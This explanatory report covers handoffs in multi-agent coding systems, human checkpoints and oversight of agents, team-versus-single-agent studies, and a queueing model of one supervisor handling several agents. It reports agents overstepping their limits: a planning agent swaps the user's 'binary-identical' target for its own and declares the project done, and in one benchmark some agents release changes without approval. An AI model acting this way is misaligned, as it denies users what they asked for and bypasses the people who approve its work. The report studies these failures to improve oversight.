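3. In the Verification phase, a manager that took no part in the work demands evidence, such as test results, and accepts or rejects the milestone.

A rejected milestone goes back to Execution with half its previous budget. A milestone that starts with b cycles can therefore have at most ⌊log₂ b⌋ rounds of correction, or three if b is 8. After that, the Strategy manager has to plan again.

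A person can follow the work on a dashboard and file a comment at any time. The Strategy manager reads the comment when it next plans, so workers aren't interrupted mid-task. If someone writes "leave out refunds" while the coder is working, the coder may still finish the export with refunds in it, and a later milestone will remove them. In the long projects that Lyu and colleagues ran, a milestone took between half an hour and four hours on average, so a comment might wait roughly that long. In urgent cases, the person can stop every agent and force a new plan.

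Lyu and colleagues had the system build a processor simulator, a database, a typesetting program and a Python interpreter. It completed 164 milestones in 142 hours for about $1,500. The verifier rejected 18.6% of the milestones it checked for the typesetting program and 5.3% of those for the simulator. It rejected none for the database or the Python interpreter, which had exact tests to work towards.

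The system also attempted the five hardest problems from ProjDevBench, a benchmark in which agents build whole programs. It scored an average of 53.2 out of 80, against 43.6 for the same model working alone in Claude Code, and generated 1.65 times as much text per attempt. It scored lower than the single agent on two problems, 62.9 against 80 and 61.4 against 68.2. These were single runs, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

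Lyu and colleagues did not test whether human comments improve the result, because they gave no human instructions after the initial brief. In the benchmark, they sent an automatic judge's results through the channel meant for people. The agents made new plans in response, so feedback can evidently reach them between phases.

Still, a person might have helped at two points in the runs. The brief for the typesetting program asked for "binary-identical" PDF files. The Strategy manager decided that this was impossible, aimed for pages that looked the same instead, and eventually declared the project finished at 99.21% average similarity. The new target may have been sensible, but the agent set it without asking the user. On one benchmark problem, the agents spent about 120 cycles, nearly a third of the work, on a bug they couldn't fix. Someone reading the reports between phases could have questioned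 the new target or called off the repair.

People who watched the agents live wanted more control than this design gives them. When they saw a worker going wrong, they wanted to correct it at once.

### A check between planning and execution

*SPOQ* (Carbowitz and Kumar, 2026) concentrates human attention at the start instead. A person and an agent break the goal into tasks of one to four hours and list which tasks depend on others. Software then scores the plan from 0 to 100 on ten measures, including whether it covers every requirement. The plan passes only if its average score is at least 95 and no score is below 90. The person also reviews the plan and can overrule the scores by giving a reason.

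Agents then carry out the tasks in waves, working at the same time on tasks that don't depend on one another. A reviewing agent scores the finished code on ten other measures. The average must again be 95, but the minimum for each measure is 80. Carbowitz and Kumar set a lower minimum here because a fault in one task is easier to repair than a bad plan that affects many.

They tested the checks and the person's contribution in separate experiments on the same four development tasks:

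| What varied | Condition | Defects per task | Tests passed | Rounds of rework |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Automatic checks | None | 0.34 | 91.25% | 3.75 |
| Automatic checks | Code only | 0.29 | 95.00% | 1.75 |
| Automatic checks | Plan and code | 0.20 | 99.75% | 1.00 |
| Human help | None | 0.47 | 96.50% | 1.00 |
| Human help | Person reviews and improves the plan | 0.03 | 99.75% | 2.50 |

Defects fell by about 94% when a person helped. But the agents also made far more corrections, changing about 104 lines of code instead of six, so some of the benefit may come from the extra work. In one experiment, SPOQ without human help had 0.47 defects per task, more than the 0.34 in the other experiment with no checks at all, so only the comparisons within each experiment are much use. Carbowitz and Kumar tested their own method on just four tasks, and they didn't fully count the cost of the person's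 time.

A smaller test gives a better idea of what the person contributed. Carbowitz and Kumar used a different model and compared plans with and without human review, but didn't have agents carry them out. The plans covered 88.75% of requirements without review and 95% with it. The reviewer's additions included a rule to enforce data ownership, the kind that could keep one customer's invoices out of another's export.

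SPOQ can still stall the rest of a project if an agent pauses to ask the person about an unclear requirement and nobody answers. Carbowitz and Kumar suggest a time limit or a second person to ask. They also acknowledge that the method depends on the reviewer's skill, because approving a bad plan will cause problems in every task that follows from it.

### Whether anyone really looks

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, the researchers interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. Twelve worked at the researchers' own company, Microsoft. The developers oversaw their agents in four ways:

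- **Control set in advance.** They wrote standing instructions and listed actions the agent must not take, though some simply kept the default settings.
- **Joint planning.** They revised plans with the agent, divided the work into small pieces, and sometimes wrote the crucial lines themselves.
- **Live monitoring.** They rarely watched an agent work. When one went wrong, some found it easier to stop it and start again with a better prompt than to steer it back.
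- **Later review.** This was the form they discussed most. It was tiring because they hadn't written the code, and because every correction could change other parts that they then had to read again.

Many developers took shortcuts to save effort in later review. Some read the agent's plan and assumed that the code followed it. Others treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, which is only as safe as the tests. They also skimmed the agent's summaries and function names for anything odd. Developers tended to trust agents most in the areas they knew least. One who was new to the programming language Go released a feature written in it after reading every line and finding that they "looked legit". Another gave two agents the same prompt and felt safer if they agreed, although both agents can make the same mistake.

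All this supports the most serious objection to checkpoints, which is that they help only if the person examines the work. A reviewer who knows about the customer's accounting software can use that knowledge only if they notice the negative amounts. Someone who approves a change without reading it may be blamed for a fault but has done nothing to prevent it, and won't understand the system any better. Ronacher worries about a future in which agents write and review code all night and people "rubber stamp in the morning".

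The interviews can't show how often these shortcuts let faults through. That would take experiments that count the errors people catch. The developers also gave their agents fairly small tasks, so a quick look may often have been enough. The researchers see the shortcuts as necessary because agents produce more than anyone can fully check. If they are right, adding checkpoints could make each one weaker, because people would have less time for it. A team would do better to use few checkpoints and ask for a specific decision at each. A reviewer can easily approve 40 changed files without reading them, but has to think about the customer to answer "Should refunds appear as negative amounts?"

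## The case for fewer handoffs, and what a handoff between agents loses

The third view is that work should change hands less often, whereas automatic routing and human checkpoints both keep the handoffs. An orchestrator can deliver the planner's instructions without the wait for a person to paste them, but if the instructions leave out the currency rule, the coder still won't have it. People who hold this view would use fewer roles, so that the agent that reads the billing code also plans the export, writes it and repairs it.

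### The argument for a single agent

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, published an early version of this argument in *Don’t Build Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2025). Its hypothetical example is a lead agent that has to build a clone of the mobile game Flappy Bird. The lead agent assigns the background to one agent and the bird to another. The background comes out looking like Super Mario Bros., the bird doesn't move like the one in the game, and a final agent has to combine the mismatched parts.

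Both agents need more than a copy of the original request, because by the time the lead agent divides the work, it has usually talked to the user and looked at some files, and any of that can change what the request means. Yan therefore recommends passing on the full record of an agent's work instead of single messages. But this doesn't help agents that work at the same time, because neither can see what the other is doing. Yan explains that "actions carry implicit decisions". Whoever writes the billing export decides how to format dates and what to do with an empty field. Nobody would think to put either decision in a ticket, so two agents that each write half of the export may decide differently.

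Yan's default is one agent that works through the whole task in sequence. If the task is too long for the model's context window, another model can compress the history into its main events and decisions, though Yan warns that this is hard to get right. Compression is also a kind of handoff, because the agent continues from a summary instead of the full history, so using a single agent doesn't eliminate handoffs entirely.

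The essay gives an example of a handoff that developers removed, but no measurements. In 2024, many coding tools had a large model describe an edit in words and a small model carry it out. The small model often misread the description because of slight ambiguities. By 2025, one model more often did both steps.

### A fact passed down a chain

jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), based on a session with Yan, compares splitting a task between agents to a game of telephone. A simple model makes the comparison more exact. Suppose the last agent in a chain needs a certain fact, and the fact survives each handoff with probability q. If the handoffs are independent, it survives k of them with probability

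q^k.

If a fact has a q = 0.95 chance of surviving each handoff, its chance of surviving five is 0.95^5, or about 0.77. If the work depends on five such facts, all of them arrive only 28% of the time (0.95^25). Cutting the chain from five handoffs to two raises the chance for a single fact to 0.90. Better notes could help even more, since raising q to 0.99 gives 0.95 with all five handoffs still in place. The model therefore supports careful handoffs as much as fewer handoffs.

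It also makes long chains look worse than they are. Agents don't learn everything from the agent before them. If the currency rule is in a project file that every agent reads, the fifth agent is as likely to know it as the first. A later check can also bring a lost fact back. If a check at the end notices the loss with probability r, the chance of a correct result becomes

q^k + (1 − q^k) × r.

With r = 0.5, the 0.77 rises to 0.89. The check works only if it uses a source outside the chain, because a tester that got its instructions from the same planner will also expect dollars.

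The model's other weakness is that it treats every loss as harmful. A long record also contains wrong guesses and abandoned attempts, and the next agent may work better without them.

### One writer with several advisers

Ten months after the original essay, Cognition was using several arrangements of agents. Yan (2026), in *Multi-Agents*, still opposes having many agents write code in parallel, but supports having one agent write while others advise it. At Cognition, a review agent finds an average of two bugs per pull request that Devin writes, and about 58% of those bugs are severe.

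The review works best if the reviewer knows nothing about the coder's session, which is an exception to Yan's earlier rule about sharing everything. Yan's first reason is that models make poorer decisions as their context gets longer, and a coder's context is very long after hours of work. The second is that a reviewer that sees only the changed code may question something the coder accepted, such as a user's request for an insecure design. The coder makes the changes and still has the information the handoff leaves out, including what the user wanted, so it can reject comments that don't fit.

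Cognition had less success when it let a cheap model consult an expensive one. The cheap model, Cognition's own SWE-1.5, was too weak to identify when it needed help or which questions to send. This worked when both models were strong. Yan found it best to give the consulted model a copy of the whole context and a broad question, such as what to do next, because a narrow question limits it to the issues the weaker model has already identified.

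Devin can also manage copies of itself on larger jobs. At first, the managers gave overly detailed instructions about code they didn't know well, and assumed that the other agents shared their context. By default, agents didn't report discoveries that mattered to the others. Cognition had to work on these problems separately and hasn't fully solved them. Yan's figures come from a company that sells these agents, and the essay doesn't compare the arrangements with a single agent on the same tasks.

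### What the next agent has to rediscover

KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, measured how much work a handoff causes for the agent that takes over. They took 75 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents fix real problems in open-source projects and hidden tests grade the result. They chose tasks that would take a person between 15 minutes and four hours. An agent running the open model Qwen started each task, and the researchers froze its work at up to three points:

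- after its first change to the source code (75 cases)
- after the first test result that followed a change (75 cases)
- after its first change in response to a failed test (31 cases, because many runs never got that far)

At each of these 181 points, a new agent took over the changed files and the original task. KC and Budathoki varied only what else it received: nothing, the full record of the first agent's actions, a free-form summary, or a structured note. They tested all four conditions with three successor models (Qwen, Gemma and Devstral), for a total of 2,172 runs.

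The structured note has 14 fields. Software fills in half of them from the logs and files, and a model writes the rest using only what the first agent had seen. The examples below are invented, for a billing export that an agent left unfinished:

| Field | Filled in by | Example |
|---|---|---|
| State of changes in the repository | Software | Source code changed |
| Changed source files | Software | export.py |
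| Other files found | Software | A scratch script |
| Test outcome after the latest change | Software | Failed |
| Latest test command | Software | The command that runs the export tests |
| Latest test evidence | Software | Row 14 has one column too many |
| Status of the task | Software | Unresolved, needs completion |
| Understanding of the problem | Model | Customers need their invoices as a CSV file |
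| Work completed | Model | Button and export function |
| Evidence observed | Model | Names without commas export correctly |
| Failures observed | Model | A comma in a company name shifts the row |
| Remaining uncertainty | Model | Whether to include refunds |
| Rollback notes | Model | The scratch script can go |
| Recommended next action | Model | Put quotation marks around names and test again |

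KC and Budathoki counted "agent events", meaning each action the agent took and each result it got back from a tool. The table gives the share of tasks solved and the median number of events after the takeover:

| What the successor received | Qwen | Gemma | Devstral |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Files only | 46.4%, 99 events | 42.5%, 49 events | 34.3%, 175 events |
| Files and full record | 52.5%, 41 events | 49.2%, 21 events | 49.2%, 73 events |
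| Files and summary | 51.4%, 53 events | 44.2%, 33 events | 43.6%, 123 events |
| Files and structured note | 50.8%, 55 events | 43.6%, 39 events | 44.8%, 125 events |

Giving the successor any information about the earlier work saved effort. It cut the median number of events by 20% to 59% and the prompt tokens that the successor had to process by 42% to 63%. The full record made the first prompt much longer, with a median of 87,000 characters against about 10,000 for either kind of note. It still reduced total prompt tokens, because the successor needed fewer steps and a model processes its context again at every step. When the researchers repeated 40 of the Qwen takeovers three times each, the savings were similar. They also used Gemma and Devstral as the first agent, which added thousands more runs, and the full record reduced events in all nine pairings of first and second agent.

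The gains in tasks solved were smaller. The full record helped all three models, but the two kinds of note made a statistically clear difference only for Devstral. In 61 of the 181 cases behind these figures, the first agent's code was already correct when the researchers stopped it, so the successor only had to leave it that way. A successor that doesn't know the task is finished may break the code. Devstral ended with correct code in 77% of these cases when given only the files, and in 93% to 98% when given a record or note.

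In 110 cases the task was unfinished, but nothing that used to work had broken. Successors with only the files solved 13.6% to 23.6% of these, depending on the model. With the best form of handoff, they solved 23.6% to 28.2%. The added information was especially useful after a failed test. Devstral solved 19.4% of those cases from the files alone and 38.7% with the full record or a summary. The files show what the first agent changed, but not which test had failed or why the agent responded as it did.

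Notes sometimes did harm. After a failed test, Gemma solved two fewer of the 31 cases with a summary than without one. KC and Budathoki found notes that described the work in general terms but left out the exact test command or a warning that mattered for the next change. Some successors trusted a wrong interpretation and acted on it, even though they had been told to check it. Full records contained so many dead ends that the useful evidence was hard to find. In one task only the agent with the full record succeeded, while in another only the agent with the structured note did, because the note identified the bug, the relevant test and the doubtful part of the unfinished repair.

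These results are a good reason to require handoff notes and to let software fill in as much of them as it can. The models were small (24 to 31 billion parameters), and the counts leave out the work of writing the notes. KC and Budathoki compared handoffs only with other handoffs, so their experiment can't show how much better the first agent would have done if it had kept the task.

### When the record makes things worse

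Users often switch to a better model when a cheap one gets stuck, and this is a common reason for a handoff. In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues (2026) tested such switches between Claude Haiku 4.5 and the stronger Opus 4.7, and between GPT-5.6 Luna and the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol. They used all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and switched models at seven points, in both directions. Including solo runs, in which one model worked alone, there were 58,000 runs. The earliest switch came at the step by which about 5% of the first model's solo runs on tasks of similar difficulty had ended, and the latest at the step by which half had.

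The second model always got the changed files. It also got either the full record, a summary written by one of the two models, or no record at all. For switches to a stronger model, Ganz and colleagues calculated what would have happened if the team had thrown everything away and let the strong model start again:

| Direction and method | Claude: solved, cost | GPT: solved, cost |
|---|---:|---:|
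| **Weak to strong** | | |
| Weak model alone | 60.7%, $0.40 | 58.7%, $0.06 |
| Strong model alone | 79.2%, $0.72 | 83.7%, $0.47 |
| Full record | 69.2%, $1.61 | 67.5%, $0.36 |
| Summary by the weak model | 71.8%, $0.75 | 68.8%, $0.27 |
| Files only | 72.4%, $0.81 | 79.7%, $0.50 |
| Restart with the strong model | 79.2%, $0.90 | 83.7%, $0.51 |
| **Strong to weak** | | |
| Weak model alone | 54.6%, $0.41 | 63.6%, $0.05 |
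| Strong model alone | 75.8%, $0.85 | 85.8%, $0.47 |
| Full record | 65.6%, $0.51 | 81.0%, $0.41 |
| Summary by the strong model | 66.8%, $0.52 | 79.8%, $0.43 |
| Files only | 60.9%, $0.59 | 75.4%, $0.43 |

The costs are averages per attempted task. The figures for a model working alone differ between the two directions because each comparison leaves out tasks the first model finished before the switch.

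For Claude, continuing the weak model's work solved fewer tasks and cost more than restarting would have. With the full record, the strong model solved 69.2% of tasks at $1.61 each. A restart would have solved 79.2% at $0.90 each, including the cost of the discarded work. The full record was expensive because the strong model processed it again at every step, so each step cost 2.2 times as much as with the weak model's summary.

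For GPT, passing on the full record cost $0.36 per attempt, compared with $0.51 for restarting, but restarting solved about 16 more tasks in every hundred. Each additional solved task therefore cost roughly 93 cents, which most companies would pay for a repair that an engineer would otherwise have to make.

In both families, the strong model solved more tasks when it got the weak model's files without the record. Ganz and colleagues suggest that a strong model may become anchored to the weak one's wrong turns, though they didn't test this directly. Telling the strong Claude model that a different model had done the earlier work raised its success rate only from 69.3% to 70.5%.

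Passing work from a strong model to a weak one went better, and the record helped. The weak Claude model solved 65.6% of tasks with the strong model's record and 60.9% with only the strong model's files. Without the record, the weak models also needed many more steps, presumably because they had to repeat work the strong model had already done. A team could save money by having a strong model investigate the problem and a cheap one finish the job. The saving was large for Claude but small for GPT, whose handoffs cost $0.41, compared with $0.47 for the strong model alone.

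The best order also depends on when the requirements arrive. In another test by Ganz and colleagues, the user revealed the requirements one message at a time. Switching from the weak to the strong Claude model recovered 86% of the difference in quality between them, while switching from strong to weak recovered only 31%. Only the last model saw the complete task. If the answer about refunds comes late, the stronger model should receive it.

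Each task had only one run per method, and the dollar figures depend on the providers' prices. But in both families, the record hurt a stronger successor and helped a weaker one.

### Which agents benefit from the record

In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki found that successors did better with the first agent's record, while Ganz and colleagues found that strong models did better without it. These results are compatible because the agents differed. The models in *Handoff Debt* were all small, so no successor was far stronger than the agent it replaced. When two agents are about equally good, the first one's findings are useful to the second. A much stronger successor could have discovered most of what the first agent found, and it may inherit mistakes it wouldn't have made.

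The measures also differed. With GPT, giving the strong model the full record shortened the average run from 25 steps to 17, which agrees with the savings KC and Budathoki found, but it also lowered the share of tasks solved from 79.7% to 67.5%. With the record, the strong model did less of the investigation that had apparently helped make it better.

Only Ganz and colleagues considered a restart. The successors in *Handoff Debt* always continued from the changed files, so that experiment can't show when a team should discard the work. A sensible policy based on both studies would be to write a full note when handing off to an agent of similar or lower ability, and to start again when switching to a much stronger one. If the unfinished work is too large to repeat, the stronger agent could get the files and perhaps a short summary.

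OpenAI's Symphony deletes a rejected attempt and starts again from the ticket, which protects the next agent from the first one's mistakes. But unless somebody adds what went wrong to the ticket, this also discards the evidence from failed tests, which was especially valuable in *Handoff Debt*. The restart figures in *The Handoff Tax* apply to switching to a better model, so they don't show that the same model would benefit from starting over.

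### Whole teams against single agents

Experiments on one handoff can't show whether a team is worthwhile, because a team may gain more from dividing the work than it loses in passing it on. Early evidence was discouraging. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) noted that teams often did barely better than single agents on popular benchmarks. They studied 1,642 recorded runs from seven team frameworks and sorted the failures into 14 kinds. The causes were badly specified tasks and roles, agents working at cross purposes, and missing or faulty checks.

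Agents that withheld information accounted for only 0.85% of the failures. This counts against the simplest version of the telephone comparison, in which the main problem is that facts don't get passed on. The figure may be too low, since someone reading a record can easily spot an agent that ignores an instruction but may miss a fact that nobody mentioned. The models were also much weaker than today's, so the proportions have probably changed.

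Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled comparison in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested single agents and four kinds of team in 260 configurations, spanning six benchmarks and models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Every arrangement had the same tools and total computing budget, so each member of a team could take fewer steps than an agent working alone.

The results depended almost entirely on the task. On financial analysis, a team with an orchestrator did 80.8% better than a single agent, because different agents could study company filings, news and operations at the same time. On a planning task in the game Minecraft, teams did 39% to 70% worse. A single agent could craft a wall by looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting it. A team had one agent handle the recipe and another the inventory, which every agent could already see, and used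 up its budget on messages. Averaged over all the benchmarks, teams did 0.3% worse.

On SWE-bench Verified, every kind of team did slightly worse than a single agent:

| Arrangement | Tasks solved |
|---|---:|
| Single agent | 52.2% |
| Orchestrator, with some direct messages between agents | 51.1% |
| Orchestrator only | 50.6% |
| Agents that discuss until they agree | 49.4% |
| Agents that work separately, with their results combined | 44.4% |

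Each configuration covered only 20 coding tasks, so the small differences near the top may be due to chance. Agents that never communicated performed clearly worst, which suggests that removing communication without also reducing the number of agents is a mistake.

Kim and colleagues also report that errors grew 17.2-fold in teams of separate agents and 4.4-fold in teams with an orchestrator. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures caused, while the rate of failed tasks rose only by a factor of about 1.1 to 1.3. The researchers also conclude that adding agents tends to hurt performance once a single agent solves more than about 45% of tasks. This is a rough tendency, since one kind of team improved on a single agent that already solved 62.9% of a set of office tasks.

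The 45% rule also assumes a fixed budget. A newer paper, *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026), evaluates recent GPT and Claude Opus models in teams that can spend more. Teams of only strong agents beat a single strong agent, but cost three to seven times as much and usually took longer. A team of 17 that included cheaper agents came within 1.4 points of a team of five strong agents and cost 70% less.

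*When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) compares single agents with agents that can delegate parts of a job, on tasks that require building a whole repository. On the ProgramBench benchmark, the teams scored 95.5 and single agents 90.7, but the teams cost 3.1 times as much. On NL2Repo, the single agent scored 94.4, a team 90.5, and a team with cheaper helpers 88.0. That difference came from one task, in which both teams left out helper code that the tests needed, apparently because no agent considered it part of its job.

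The team had a clearer advantage in speed. In six pairs of shorter runs on two tasks, it was always ahead after two hours. After four hours, the single agent roughly matched the team's two-hour scores, with 66.5 against the team's 70.5 on one task and 71.4 against 69.6 on the other. In longer runs, the team could lose its lead if an edit broke code that other parts depended on.

Some of the team's advantage may not come from teamwork. Clearing a single agent's context made it start faster, and on one task this closed most of the gap with the team. Each new team member starts with a clean context, and a single agent can do the same if it leaves itself a good note.

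A team of agents has only a small advantage over a single agent given the same computing time. *CodeTeam* (Wang et al., 2026) compared its team with a single agent given about 30 hours of computing per attempt, roughly what the team used. The team passed 48.25% of the tests and the single agent 45.80%. A company deciding whether to run a team should therefore compare it with a single agent given the same computing time, since much of the team's apparent gain may come from the extra computing.

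Some handoffs are unavoidable because the people involved know different things and have authority over different parts of the product. *SWE-Team-Bench* (2026) recreates this situation in 250 scenarios, in which four or five agents each act for a different owner, with private evidence and part of the authority to approve a change. The agents completed the approval process much more often than they produced code that passed the tests. When one of them couldn't verify a change, some teams waited until they ran out of turns, and others released it without approval. Merging the roles wouldn't be a solution if the company has good reasons to keep the information or authority separate.

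A single agent is the obvious choice for the billing export because the work is small and every part depends on the others. Dividing it would add handoffs and save almost no time. A team makes more sense for a large job with parts that agents can build separately, especially if finishing sooner is worth several times the cost.

### One engineer with four agents

A company can also remove handoffs between people. *One Developer Is All You Need* (Vilas Boas, Pinto and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Brazilian bank Itaú Unibanco built a digital signature service. The bank had planned to give four people six three-week sprints, but one senior engineer built it with four agents in three sprints, in August and September 2025. One agent worked on requirements, another on specifications, and two wrote code. The engineer closely supervised the agent that wrote the business rules and left routine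 infrastructure code to the other coding agent.

The project delivered all five planned features. The engineer accepted 90% of the agents' code at the first review without structural changes, and later validation found one defect, an accessibility bug. Vilas Boas and colleagues attribute most of the time saved to faster coordination rather than faster coding. In an ordinary team, an engineer with a question for a security or design specialist might wait days for a meeting. On this project, the engineer could ask an agent and get an answer within minutes.

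This supports fewer handoffs between people, but not the use of a single agent, because work still passed from the requirements agent to the specification agent and then to the coders. The engineer checked it along the way, which depended on having spent four years in the bank's systems and knowing when an answer was wrong. Even so, the most common cause of rework was an undocumented rule in an older system that was missing from the specification. The agents then wrote code that broke the rule, and fixing it took more work than writing a fuller specification would have.

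One person did the work of four in less time, which is a large gain, but its exact size is uncertain. The paper reports that effort per unit of complexity fell by 51%, from 8.93 hours to 2.2, but that is a fall of about 75%. The bank's ordinary team had a record of delivering four or five features in four sprints, so it might have finished in four or five sprints instead of the planned six. The engineer was also one of the researchers, and there was no second team for comparison.

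The arrangement also left the bank dependent on one person's knowledge of the system. If the engineer had fallen ill or left, a successor would have had only the specifications and decision records to work from. Vilas Boas and colleagues would prefer two engineers who each check how the other directs the agents, with a product specialist available part-time. They haven't tested this setup, and it would bring back some of the handoffs the project had removed.

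The average time to finish a piece of work didn't fall as output rose. It was 15 days in the first sprint, 20 in the second and 18 in the third. The engineer could get quick answers from the agents, but the work still had to wait for accessibility approval, scheduled validation and other teams at the bank.

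## How long agents wait for one supervisor: a queueing model

At Itaú, one engineer supervised four agents, and OpenAI's engineers were comfortable with three to five sessions. Long before coding agents existed, researchers who wanted one operator to control several robots asked how many machines one person can supervise. Their answer, combined with queueing theory (the mathematics of waiting lines), explains why adding a few more agents increases delays so sharply.

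### Fan-out

Fan-out is the number of agents one person can supervise before some of them stand idle. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, calculate it from two times: how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and how long a person needs to get it going again. In terms of agents,

fan-out = running time / handling time + 1.

Suppose a coding agent runs for 30 minutes on average before it needs its supervisor, who takes six minutes to answer a question or check a result. While one agent runs, the supervisor can handle five others, so fan-out is 30/6 + 1 = 6. The rest of this section uses these invented times.

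A longer running time doesn't always help. Olsen and Goodrich describe a robot that accepts instructions in formal logic. It might work alone for a long time, but writing the instructions could take so much effort that the operator gains nothing. Likewise, if more detailed tickets let agents run for 60 minutes but take 15 minutes each to write, fan-out falls from six to five. Fan-out also doesn't measure useful work. A robot that drives more slowly needs attention less often, so its fan-out rises even though it gets less done.

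The equation assumes that the supervisor turns to each agent the moment it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, corrected it by adding the time a machine waits:

fan-out = running time / (handling time + waiting time) + 1.

If each request in the coding example waits four minutes, fan-out is 30/10 + 1 = 4. Waiting time includes the time a request queues for a busy operator and the time before the operator notices a problem. The time needed to recover the context counts as handling time, and Cummings and Mitchell couldn't measure it separately.

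To test the correction, 12 people each supervised four simulated drones in two 30-minute sessions. Problems the operator hadn't noticed caused an average wait of 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds in the queue and 82 seconds of handling. Including the waits lowered the estimated fan-out by 36% to 67%, depending on how much the software helped. The drop was 36% even when the drones fired by themselves unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. Another version of the software recommended schedule changes, and its users became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they lost track of the drones. Only three people used each version, so the differences between versions are uncertain.

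Supervisors of coding agents overlook requests too. For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people who use agents daily. One missed the end of a run "all the time", even while watching for it. Most switched to other work while they waited, and often became absorbed in it for longer than they intended.

Better displays may help. Long and colleagues gave 16 developers six small tickets to finish in 20 minutes, with and without a tool that plans the work and flags agents in need of attention. With the tool, they finished an average of 5.7 tickets instead of 4.2 and ran 3.25 agents at their peak instead of 2.31. They didn't feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting agents. The experiment left out code review and merging, and its results don't show how much of the benefit came from the flags and how much from the planning.

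### A queue with a fixed number of agents

The corrected equation needs a waiting time, but the waiting time itself depends on the number of agents. A standard model from factories solves this problem. The textbook chapter *Machine-repairmen problem* describes a fixed number of machines that occasionally break down and wait for one repairer, much as agents stop and wait for one supervisor.

Suppose one person supervises N agents. Each agent runs for a mean time 1/λ before it needs the person, who takes a mean time 1/μ to handle the request. Let r = λ/μ, which is 6/30 = 0.2 in the example. Let P(n) be the share of time when exactly n agents need the person, including the one being helped.

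The other N − n agents are still running, and only they can send new requests. Over a long period, the number of agents in need must rise from n − 1 to n as often as it falls back, so

P(n−1) × (N − n + 1)λ = P(n) × μ.

Applying this repeatedly, starting from P0, the share of time when nobody needs the person, gives

P(n) = P0 × [N!/(N−n)!] × r^n.

All the shares must add up to 1, so

P0 = 1 / Σ [N!/(N−n)!] r^n, for n from 0 to N.

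The person is busy for the remaining share, 1 − P0, and therefore completes μ(1 − P0) requests per minute. Each agent gets its turn once every N/(μ(1 − P0)) minutes. That cycle consists of running, waiting and handling, so subtracting the running and handling times leaves the mean wait:

W = N/(μ(1 − P0)) − 1/λ − 1/μ.

With six agents, the sum is 5.21, so P0 is 0.19 and the person is busy 81% of the time. Each cycle takes 6 × 6/0.808 = 44.5 minutes. Of these, 30 are running and six are handling, which leaves a wait of 8.5 minutes. The last column of the table shows how long a ticket takes if it needs the supervisor five times:

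| Agents | Mean wait | Agents working | Person busy | Requests handled per hour | Time per ticket |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0 min | 83% | 17% | 1.7 | 3 h |
| 3 | 2.3 min | 78% | 47% | 4.7 | 3 h 11 min |
| 6 | 8.5 min | 67% | 81% | 8.1 | 3 h 43 min |
| 10 | 25.1 min | 49% | 98% | 9.8 | 5 h 6 min |

Six agents sharing one supervisor sometimes have to wait because their requests come at uneven intervals. Sometimes several agents need the person at once, and at other times none do. The person can't use the quiet periods to answer questions that agents haven't asked yet. The simple fan-out equation predicts no waiting for six agents, which would be true if their requests were perfectly evenly spaced.

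Going from six agents to ten nearly triples the wait, but the person handles only 21% more requests. With ten agents, the person is busy almost all the time, so each further agent adds about six minutes, the time it takes to handle one request, to every agent's wait. Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. In the example, the person would pass 70% with the fifth agent.

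The results don't depend on how running times vary around their average, but they do depend on how handling times vary. The formula assumes many short requests and a few long ones, in what statisticians call an exponential distribution. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, show what happens when the variation is greater. They use a simpler queue, in which requests keep coming at the same average rate however many are already waiting. The mean wait is then proportional to

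(1 + c²)/2,

where c² is the variance of the handling time divided by the square of its mean. This factor is 1 for the exponential distribution. Suppose instead that nine requests out of ten take one minute and the tenth takes 51. The average is still six minutes, but c² is 6.25 and the factor is 3.6. With a fixed number of agents the effect is weaker, because an agent that is waiting asks nothing new.

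Bartolucci and Vivo expect AI to make handling times vary in this way. Most drafts need only a quick check, but a few contain errors that the check misses and that take a long time to repair later. A team could therefore report a lower average handling time while its queue gets longer.

### Automating half the requests

Suppose software answers a random half of the ten agents' requests, correctly and instantly. Each agent then works for an average of 60 minutes between requests to the person, so r falls to 0.1. The mean wait drops from 25.1 minutes to 10.4, and agents work 79% of the time instead of 49%. They get 60% more done, while the person handles 20% fewer requests.

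Halving the handling time to three minutes would raise the share of time agents work by the same amount, because that share depends only on r. A team could try to do this without automating any decisions, for example by having each agent attach the relevant evidence to its question.

Teams will probably automate the easy requests first, rather than choosing at random. Suppose half the requests take three minutes on average and the other half nine, and software takes over the short ones. The person then gets half as many requests, but they take nine minutes each, and an agent still waits about 27 minutes for an answer. Because agents wait only half as often, they work more than before, 62% of the time. But this is much less than the 79% they would work if the same number of requests were automated at random. To predict the benefit, a team needs to know how many minutes of the person's time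 automation will save, not just how many requests it will handle.

### Handling time that grows with interruptions

The model assumes that each request takes six minutes to handle, however many agents there are. But a supervisor who turns from a database problem to the billing agent's request has to remember what that agent was doing. With six agents, if this adds four minutes to each request, the mean wait rises from 8.5 minutes to 23, and the supervisor handles 5.7 requests per hour instead of 8.1. Adding agents can therefore reduce the total number of requests handled. If having ten agents raised the handling time to eight minutes, the supervisor would answer 7.5 requests per hour, fewer than the 8.1 for six agents at six minutes each.

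Research on programmers suggests that regaining context can take this long. In *Resumption Strategies for Interrupted Programming Tasks*, Parnin and Rugaber analysed about 10,000 recorded sessions of 85 programmers, counting a new session after any break of at least 15 minutes. In sessions that included editing, programmers made their first edit within a minute only 10% of the time, and took over 30 minutes about 30% of the time. They usually looked through other parts of the code first. *Programmer Interrupted*, a later summary of this research, puts the usual delay before editing at 10 to 15 minutes.

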